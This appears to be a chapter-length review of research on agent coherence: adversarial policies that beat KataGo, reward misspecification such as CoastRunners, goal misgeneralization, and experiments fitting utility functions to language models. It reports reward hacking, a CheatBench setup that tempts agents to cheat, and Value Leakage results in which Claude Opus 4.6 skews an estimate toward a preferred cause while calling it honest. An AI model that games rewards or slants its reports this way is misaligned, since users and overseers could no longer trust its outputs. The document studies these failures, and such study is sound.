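| Make the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
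| Make the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Leela was consistent most of the time, but on about 180 of 200,000 boards (0.09%), just turning or mirroring the position changed its estimate by more than half the distance from a draw to a win. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

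When Fluri and colleagues let Leela examine eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. They also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the boards that produce the largest disagreements. With Leela examining 1,600 positions, this search found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did. A failure rate measured on ordinary positions can therefore greatly underestimate how often someone deliberately searching for failures would find them.

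Another engine, Stockfish, can score positions with either a neural network or a formula designed by chess experts, so it can be used to test whether writing the scoring function by hand helps. Fluri and colleagues tested both versions. Most valuations differed by no more than 0.25, but they again found failures on every check. Hand-written rules of thumb can treat two equivalent boards differently, and a search that has to stop early may stop at different places.

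Leela is predictable in the sense that anyone with a copy of the engine and the same settings can reproduce its valuation of a board exactly, but not in the sense that they can assume it will give an equivalent board the same valuation.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applied similar tests to six language models, which normally value a position without searching through the moves that could follow. All six failed badly on rotated boards. No model gave valuations within three pawns of each other for more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs, and most responses without a valuation wrongly called the rotated position illegal. Leela did much better, which suggests that a dedicated evaluation and a search procedure help, but the systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

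### Beating a superhuman Go program

An inconsistent valuation often does no harm, because the engine may still pick the right move. A superhuman program beats ordinary opponents anyway. However, the Go program KataGo can lose to an opponent that looks for its mistakes.

KataGo, like Leela, uses learned estimates at every move and refines them by search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it.

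The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers blocked this trick with a rule against early passing and trained another adversary. The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often revised that estimate only one move before the capture.

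The ring attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

Yet the adversary that beats KataGo is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. The Elo formula would give it almost no chance against KataGo, which beats professionals. The formula fails here because it assumes that one number can describe each player's strength. An observer who knew KataGo's goal and its record against humans would have confidently predicted the wrong winner.

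People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The old adversary then lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network when that network searched 4,096 positions per move.

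In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses against adversarial attacks. The first, used by KataGo's developers, was more training on attack positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to resist each new adversary before the next one trained against it. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

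| Program attacked | Attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some training on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, new attacks added to training | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
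| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network received the forbidden moves as an input.

The repairs helped somewhat, and extra search often helped the repaired programs further. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, the ring attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. After the arms race, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move and 4% when it examined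 4,096.

It is therefore easy to defend against a fixed attack, but much harder to defend against an opponent who can adapt. Humans find the variations on the ring attack about equally easy to handle, but what KataGo learned from one did not carry over well to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that practises only against itself may never try the moves that would expose the weakness. The volunteers who train KataGo began switching its practice games to transformer networks in August 2026, but this may not remove the weakness, since the vision transformer also lost to ring attacks.

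*When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports similar results in other games. It tests agents that learned by playing against themselves, mostly at simplified forms of poker. These agents used the game's payoffs only in training. The attacker is more powerful than Wang's adversary because it can remove some of the agents' available moves. Choosing which moves to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a related game with 5,531 states. Further training did not help the agents recover.

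KataGo's failure resembles the proxy failures that theorists describe. Its estimate of who is winning is a proxy for winning. The estimate is very accurate on the positions that arose in practice, but the adversary searches for positions where it is wrong. A correct goal doesn't prevent this, because KataGo can't directly compute whether a position is winning and has to act on the estimate.

### When the score rewards the wrong thing

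Outside such games, designers can also get the formula wrong. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes the best-known example, which comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. An agent trained to maximize points found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players. The agent used the score only during training, and the finished policy repeated the behavior that had earned points.

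Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied how such failures change as agents become more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), they built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: managing traffic, responding to a pandemic, treating diabetes and playing the video game Riverraid. One pandemic proxy ignored the political damage from restrictions. The diabetes proxy included the risk to the patient's health but not the cost of treatment. The agents again used these proxies only in training.

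In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. For example, with ten cars on a motorway and two on a slip road, merging might slow all twelve to 60 km/h. If the two cars stopped and waited instead, the other ten could drive at 80 km/h, and the average speed would be about 67 km/h. Waiting would therefore earn a higher reward, although two drivers would never reach their destinations. Pan and colleagues found that small networks let cars merge, while larger ones learned to block the slip road.

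In these experiments, agents were made more capable with larger neural networks, longer training, and finer controls or clearer observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Sometimes the true reward dropped abruptly at some level of capability because the agent had switched to a different strategy. An engineer who extrapolated from tests of only the smaller agents would have missed the change. In the traffic experiment, reading the formula for the proxy reward would have helped more, because cars stopped on a slip road needn't lower the score by much, whatever the size of the agent's neural network.

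Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan later found similar failures in the same kinds of simulation in *Correlated Proxies* (2025). They trained agents on traffic, pandemic and diabetes tasks, and optimising the proxy again made true performance worse than the starting policy's. Performance fell less when they kept the agent close to the situations that the starting policy visits.

Researchers now also build such traps for language models. In one set of tasks in *CheatBench* (2026), an agent is told to win a chess or Go game from a favourable position against Stockfish or KataGo, which the task describes as another model's agent. Besides making moves, the agent can open files and send requests to other software, and the instructions don't explicitly forbid help from an engine. The designers want to know how well the agent itself plays, but the stated objective is just to win. Unlike the agent that steered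 the boat in CoastRunners, a language model is given its objective in words when it acts.

### When the reward is right but the agent learns another goal

Training an agent with a correct reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue what was rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrated this with an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent earned a reward for collecting it. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully and ran to the end of the level, often passing the coin on the way.

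Collecting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agents collected far more than they could use.

The researchers could reduce the problem in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, but only because they knew that the coin's position was the source of the ambiguity.

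These agents used the reward only in training. An agent that used the written rule "a coin is worth 10 points" to score each plan before acting would turn back for the coin, provided it could recognise one and predict where its moves would lead. This advantage mostly disappears if the scoring component is learned, because a network trained on the same levels to predict reward could just as easily give a high score to the right-hand wall.

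### Stating the utilities to a language model

A designer can give a language model the utility of each outcome. The model can then use these utilities when making a choice, but nothing forces it to.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested this with choices between acting and holding back. One of their cases concerns a student who may drop out. Unnecessary academic support costs 100, and failing to support a student who does drop out costs 1,000. If the chance of dropping out is p, support has an expected cost of (1 − p) · 100 and holding back has an expected cost of p · 1,000. Support is therefore cheaper whenever p is above

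100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 0.091.

The researchers first asked each model to estimate a probability from the evidence alone. In a fresh conversation, they then gave it the same evidence with the costs, and asked for both a probability and a decision. This separates two errors. A model may change its probability when only the costs have changed, or it may choose an action that doesn't follow from the probability it has just stated. The researchers wrote 200 cases from 20 datasets, combined each with five pairs of costs, and described every combination in eight ways, for example as buying insurance or placing a bet.

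The six models had between 2 and 12 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Yamin and colleagues expected the models to handle such simple choices, but the models failed badly in both ways. Earlier tests had found the leading models imperfect but fairly coherent.

The researchers then trained the small models to keep their original probability and choose the action with the lower expected cost. The training did not use whether the student had actually dropped out, so it taught coherence rather than accuracy. The models became much more coherent, including on subjects and descriptions that were not in the training data. In another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text, in which case a coherent model should decline to decide. Five of the six models did best when one copy checked whether both costs were present and another made the decision.

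*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) found a similar gap between the beliefs models stated and the actions they took in games with hidden information, such as an opponent's cards. On a scale where 0 is choosing at random and 1 is always acting on the stated belief, models of 12 to 14 billion parameters scored between 0.05 and 0.24.

### DeLLMa: doing the arithmetic outside the model

In *DeLLMa*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure in which a language model supplies beliefs and preferences, and ordinary code, rather than the model, chooses the option with the highest expected utility. They tested it on decisions in farming and finance, such as which fruit to plant.

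The procedure has four steps:

- The model lists unknown factors that could affect the result, such as the weather or demand, with a few possible values for each.
- It rates each value on a six-point verbal scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The program converts the ratings to probabilities and draws sample futures from them.
- The model ranks small batches of combinations, such as "plant avocados, and there is a drought", by how well they serve the user's goal. The program fits a utility to each combination.
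- The program averages the utilities for each action and picks the highest.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. It assumes that the model ranks x above y with probability

e^u(x) / (e^u(x) + e^u(y)).

If the model ranks x above y three times out of four, the fitted utility of x is ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than that of y.

DeLLMa was up to 40% more accurate in its choices than direct prompting and two other prompting methods. It also lets a user see which forecast or utility led to a recommendation. A farmer who disagrees with the estimated chance of a drought can change only that number and rerun the last step.

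The utility function may not have produced this gain, because DeLLMa also makes the model list the unknowns, forecast them one by one and answer many more questions, any of which might improve its choices. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of computation. One weakness of the procedure is that it treats the factors as independent to keep the calculation manageable, although drought and high fruit prices tend to occur together.

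The fitting step can also hide incoherence. Suppose that in different batches the model ranks apples above pears, pears above avocados, and avocados above apples. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same utility, and the program then maximises the fitted function without any sign that something is wrong. The final choice is coherent with that function, but the function may not represent anything stable in the model's answers.

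### Whether any utility function fits the answers

Several recent systems ask a language model what a person would pay for something, fit a utility function to the answers and then act on it. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether any single utility function could reproduce such answers, without having a system act on the function.

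The researchers gave six models a short description of a traveller or tenant, such as someone who mainly wants a low fare. In some questions, they asked the models for the most this person would pay for an item. In others, they presented two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

The first test checks whether the model's direct comparison of two offers agrees with its comparisons of each with a third. Suppose flight A costs $300, flight B costs $350, and the model answers that B could cost $40 more before the person stopped preferring it. If the model separately answers that a third offer, M, is $30 better than A and that B is $30 better than M, then B should be $60 better than A, which is $20 more than the direct answer.

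The second test uses the other kind of question. If the model's answers put the most the person would pay at $400 for flight A and $500 for flight B, then A is worth $100 more than its price and B is worth $150 more. B should therefore be $50 better, which differs from the direct answer by $10. Ford and colleagues divide each gap by the average price of the two offers, here $325, which gives about 6% for the first test and 3% for the second.

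They asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, to separate lasting disagreements from random variation. For each description, they also found the utility function that best fit all the average answers, giving every flight, apartment or hotel room its own free value. The table shows the typical remaining error, in dollars and as a share of price.

| Model | Flights | Apartments (monthly rent) | Hotels |
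|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) |

For five models, random variation could not explain the errors in any of the nine combinations of market and description. For Qwen, this was true in only four. Qwen's errors for flights and hotels were still the largest of all, so the lower count doesn't mean it was more consistent. Its answers probably varied more from one call to the next, which makes a lasting disagreement harder to detect.

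The hotel figures look much worse partly because of the experiment's design. The fitted function had 19 free values to match 38 flight answers, but only three to match 23 hotel answers. The hotel questions also covered extreme cases, with prices from $100 to $1,000 and ratings from half a star to five stars.

The second test found more disagreement than the first. Depending on the model, it detected a gap in 42% to 88% of comparisons, while the first test did so in 6% to 69%. Adding up the second test's results across all six models gives a clearer picture of what the gaps mean in practice:

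| | Comparisons | Gap detected | Gap of at least a quarter of the price | Preferred offer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 108 | 76% | 6% | 11% |
| Apartments | 108 | 63% | 3% | 6% |
| Hotels | 72 | 85% | 51% | 1% |

A reversal means that the two kinds of question clearly favour different offers. Hotels have by far the largest gaps but almost no reversals, probably because the hotel offers differed so much in value that even a large error left the same one ahead, whereas a few dollars could decide between two similar flights. A small error in utilities matters most near a threshold, as it did for the delivery robot's routes.

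Breaking a comparison into smaller steps widened the gap. On four test routes between offers, GPT-OSS's average gap rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen, and Claude's rose from 6% to 17%. A system that builds its utilities from many small comparisons could accumulate a large error, though four routes are too few to establish a general rule.

The tests support a slightly weaker claim than the paper's title. They assume that spending an extra dollar reduces a person's utility by the same amount at any price, which isn't true of someone with a fixed budget. A traveller who can spend only $600 might much prefer the five-star room and still never offer $1,000 for it. A utility function that included the budget might fit some answers that these tests reject. Ford and colleagues acknowledge this limit and that people also give inconsistent answers to such questions. They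 collected no human answers, so it isn't clear whether the models are any less consistent than the customers they stand in for.

Their result still matters for anyone who wants to make a language model coherent by adding a utility function. The program will consistently maximise whatever function it has fitted, but that function can depend on which kind of question the designer asked. A different kind of question would sometimes have led to a different purchase.

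### How few direct comparisons there are

The simplest way to test what an explicit utility function adds would be to run the same agent with and without it and change nothing else. Such experiments are very rare. DeLLMa comes closest because it uses the same language models as the methods it is compared with, but it changes several things at once, and its main result is about accuracy. Yamin and colleagues compare the same models before and after training but state the costs both times, and both versions of Stockfish have a scoring function, so neither comparison includes an agent without an explicit objective.

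*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) also uses explicit utility functions, but to test how well one language model can find the best option for another by talking to it. Language models played school principals, parents and officials who needed a timetable for ten schools with three possible start times. Each role had a hidden utility function that scored all 59,049 possible timetables. A second language model talked to the role-player, wrote a formula for what the role-player seemed to want and ran software to find the best timetable under that formula. It found the timetable with the highest hidden utility 65% of the time after a full conversation, but only 17% of the time after a single exchange, even when the role-player tried to explain everything at the start. A computer can easily search so few timetables, so most of the difficulty probably lay in getting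 the formula right.

Researchers could run a fair test of consistency with few resources. They could reword each problem several ways and collect a language model's probabilities and utilities for every rewording. The model would choose directly in one condition, and a program would calculate the choice from those numbers in the other. Researchers could then count how often the choice changed in each condition. Collecting the numbers only once would prove very little, because the program would then make the same choice for every rewording. Ford and colleagues' results suggest that the numbers themselves would change with the wording.

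## Experiments on language models that have no explicit utility function

A second way to judge what an explicit utility function adds is to see how coherent agents can be without one, as most language models are. Researchers ask a model to choose between many pairs of options and fit an as-if utility function to its answers. Any behaviour fits some utility function that scores whole histories, so researchers usually give each outcome a single score and test the function on choices they didn't use to fit it.

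### Preferences between 500 outcomes

Most of this work responds to an experiment in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They collected short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

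The function they fitted treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve, so a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. If outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), the chance that the model picks x over y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time.

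The largest models' preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes. Coin tosses would produce circular preferences in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The fitted utility function also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models.

Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent when they are complete and transitive, which is less than expected utility theory requires. They tested expected utility separately by asking models to compare outcomes with lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100. They fitted a utility to each lottery and compared it with the average utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models, even when a model had to work out the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election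 roughly matched the average over individual candidates.

The researchers could also estimate the fitted utilities from the models' internal activations with a simple linear formula, and the estimates were more accurate for larger models. So the function may correspond to something inside a large model, but this doesn't show that the model uses it to choose. A test of free-form answers gave mixed evidence that it does. Asked which painting it would save from a museum fire, for example, a model could name any painting in the collection. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so an observer who relied on the fitted function would do far better than guessing from a long list but would still often be wrong.

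Their evidence for completeness is weaker. They measured how decisively a model chose between two outcomes, and larger models were more decisive. But a forced choice can't reveal a preferential gap, because the graduate who is torn between two jobs would also have to answer "A" or "B". A model that always answers "A", whichever outcome that is, gives each outcome half the wins, which makes it look indifferent.

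### Making one option better

A model that prefers a decent bicycle to a free weekend in Rome should also prefer an excellent bicycle to that weekend. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built a test on this idea. They took statements from Mazeika's list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, changing one feature at a time. People revised some of these seven-step ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in the right order. 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

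The researchers then compared each step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, with the options in each order half the time. This gives seven win rates for each ladder and statement. A set passes the monotonicity test if the win rate never falls as the option improves:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

A set of win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 passes the test, but it would fail if the fifth rate were 0.48. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, there are 3,000 such tests per model.

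| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning before answering raised the score of every GPT-5.4 model but lowered GLM-4.5-Hybrid's. Larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Two much smaller models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, scored 58.2% and 60.0% without reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

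When Ajayi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose between two steps of the same ladder, it picked the better one 99% of the time. It would therefore almost always pick step 5 over step 4. If it also picks step 4 over some statement, and that statement over step 5, its preferences are circular.

This is compatible with the low rate of circles that Mazeika's team found. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 usually differ a lot in value, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder are close enough for a small inconsistency to reverse a choice. Each model can also fail the test at any of six steps. If the steps were independent, GPT-5.4's score of 58.6% would mean that it got about 91% of individual steps right. Even a small dip counts as a failure, although it creates no circle if the model still usually picks the ladder's option.

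The test can also be too lenient. Win rates that never change pass, so a model that ignored the ladder completely would score 100%. Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but its win rates were notably flat, and a separate statistical test found a clear trend in only 58% of its sets, the lowest share of any model. Reasoning also reduced this share in all three GPT-5.4 models, from 77% to 66% in the largest. Part of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from models attending less to the improvements, and the scores are a poor guide to which model is most coherent.

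The direction of the effect is easier to predict than the individual choices. The researchers fitted a simple formula to 80% of the comparisons for each ladder and used it to predict the rest. Knowing the step improved the prediction for about 95% of ladders. So an observer can expect a model to choose a much better version of an option more often, but not necessarily a slightly better one.

Scores also varied by subject. Without reasoning, the models averaged 68% on ladders about life and species, 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training text contains more disagreement about religion and freedom. This is plausible, but there was only one ladder about religion and three about personal freedom, so a few badly written steps could also have lowered those scores.

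### What changes when the menu changes

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied a simpler choice. They offered twelve models a menu of investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and had the model answer with a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces at each step. Before it answers, a model computes a score for every possible token. The probability of each token is proportional to

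e^(score / temperature),

where temperature is a setting that controls how random the answers are. Researchers can read the scores of an open model directly, so they can see how strongly it leans towards an option as well as which option it picks.

The models were at or near perfect on transitivity. They also preferred higher returns and lower risk, and responded smoothly to gradual changes in either. But moving an investment to a different place on the menu could change its score. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than another could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same when a third joins them. (This is not the independence axiom of expected utility theory.)

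These changes rarely reverse a choice. Suppose investment A's score is 2 points higher than B's, and a new menu reduces the lead to 1. At a temperature of 1, the chance of choosing A drops from 88% to 73%, so A is still more likely than B. If the lead had been half a point, the same 1-point drop would have made B more likely.

These scores are numbers inside the model that determine what it picks, but they aren't an explicit utility function, because each score belongs to an answer such as "A" in one particular prompt rather than to an investment. The delivery robot gives a late parcel a 6 wherever "late" appears in the list, whereas a language model computes new scores for every prompt, with no guarantee that they will be consistent.

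All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so customers of different companies could get different portfolios from the same menu. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to match several preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched them closely. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations outside the training data. Designers can thus write down a utility function and train a model to behave as though it had that function, but they then have to test how well the training worked.

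*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) proposes measuring how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility with a single number, α. If one option's expected utility exceeds another's by D, the odds of choosing it are e^(αD) to 1. The expected utility of the delivery robot's fast route is 0.25 higher than that of the slow one on a scale from 0 to 1, so an agent with an α of 1 takes the fast route 56% of the time and one with an α of 10 takes it 92% of the time. In simulations where the true values were known, realistic amounts of data were enough to estimate α but revealed little about the agent's beliefs and utilities, because a change in one could make up for a change in the other. A researcher can therefore find that a model is maximising something fairly consistently without finding out what it is maximising. Helzner also tried the method on two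 older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mainly to show that it works.

### Whether fitted preferences predict conduct

Fitted utilities can reveal preferences that developers did not intend. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's fitted utility for one Japanese life was about the same as for ten American lives, although its answers to direct questions may contradict this. The importance of such a preference depends on whether it affects anything besides the model's answers to forced choices.

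Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering models a prize. They first fitted utility functions to seven models' choices about religions, animal species, countries and political policies. The functions predicted choices left out of the fitting with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Zhou and Ackerman then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from a terminal illness. Each prompt had two versions, one offering an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and one offering an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models picked the better entry without seeing the prize.

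| First prompt | Second prompt | First entry judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranked high | Prize the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Plea to try hard | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize | No prize | 40.5% |

Offering a model a prize it preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of its essays. The margin of error for the 51.2% runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which includes an even split. A bigger gap in utility between the two prizes didn't produce a difference, and neither did letting the models reason first. The plea to try hard shows that the models could have written better essays and that the judges would have noticed.

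Models did worse work for the harmful prizes, which complicates this result because it shows they took some account of what winning would lead to. But Zhou and Ackerman chose these prizes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the drop in quality may reflect that training rather than a general habit of working towards preferred outcomes. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor, and an expected utility maximiser that thought the prize was fictional would have no reason to write a better essay for it either. The researchers couldn't afford to test the latest frontier models.

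In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute used two separate methods to confirm that five frontier models had highly consistent preferences. Without being told to act on them, all five models gave simulated users donation advice that matched their own preferences, and refused requests more often when the requests concerned entities they liked less. Two models were also slightly more accurate, by less than one percentage point, on reading questions that involved a preferred entity, while one showed the opposite pattern and two showed neither. The researchers found no effect of preferences on complex tasks that the models carried out as agents.

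A model's values can also affect its estimates. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them the user would donate to a good cause or a bad one depending on whether the estimate passed a threshold. In one case, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept revising its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly calling its estimates honest. When asked to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user, several models more often picked the one they had rated higher.

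In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, so the finding that preferences don't affect performance on agentic tasks may not hold for every task. Still, preferences have so far affected what models recommend, refuse and estimate more reliably than how well they perform tasks. This is reassuring for someone who uses a model to write a grant abstract, but two models with the same instructions may favour different charities when someone asks which one to support.

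Predictions can also fail when the model has something at stake. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* fitted utilities to models' answers to questions and used them to predict the last round of several games, when the models had no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would earn for itself. Errors about its partner's earnings and the environment varied by game and model.

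Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models do the tasks they chose, to try to avoid a gap between what the models said and what they did. The models chose between short and long versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, as in Mazeika's experiment, but several models also strongly favored the first or second option regardless of its content.

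The results also suggest that a new model's preferences could be predicted from those of other models, without fitting a function to it. Two models' rankings of ten types of question typically had a correlation of 0.79. Both would tend to choose explaining a concept over recommending a product, for instance. All 20 models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. The correlation was lower for professional work, around 0.5 to 0.6, so predictions based on other models' choices would be less accurate there.

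### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A fitted utility function summarises a model's average choices, but an agent can also vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

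Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half averages 10, so all of its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1. The delivery robot that keeps breaking glass is like the first model because it repeats the same error.

This measure has little to do with coherent preferences in the decision theorist's sense. Someone who guesses at random in a quiz may have perfectly coherent preferences but not know the answer.

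The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance.

Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had higher error-incoherence, even though they were about as accurate as the short ones. But giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be a sign that the model is struggling rather than the cause of its inconsistency.

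Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. For example, if squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, total error drops from 20 to 3, but error-incoherence rises from 20% to 67%. A user of the improved model would see fewer mistakes and less variation, but would find the remaining mistakes harder to anticipate.

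Averaging E answers to the same question divides the variance by about E but doesn't change the bias, so averaging 32 answers removes almost all of the variance. This works for quiz questions, but an agent can't average over actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### Networks that imitate an optimiser

One experiment in the paper comes close to comparing an explicit objective with a learned imitation of it. Hägele and colleagues wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by repeatedly stepping in the steepest downhill direction. The descent is difficult because the bowl curves 50 times more sharply in some directions than in others. They recorded many descents and trained networks of different sizes to predict the next step from the current position, with both written out as digits. The program calculates each step from the function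 itself, while the networks were trained only on examples of the steps.

The researchers then had each network descend using only its own predictions. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned where to go faster than they learned to get there reliably. In every network, the share of error due to variance grew as the descent went on. Small networks eventually lost the path and stopped making progress, which limited their variance.

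This is a toy problem with one simple objective, and the networks had to copy a program rather than reach a goal by trial and error. But it shows that an agent without an explicit utility function can behave as though it had the right one and still be less reliable than a program that uses that function.

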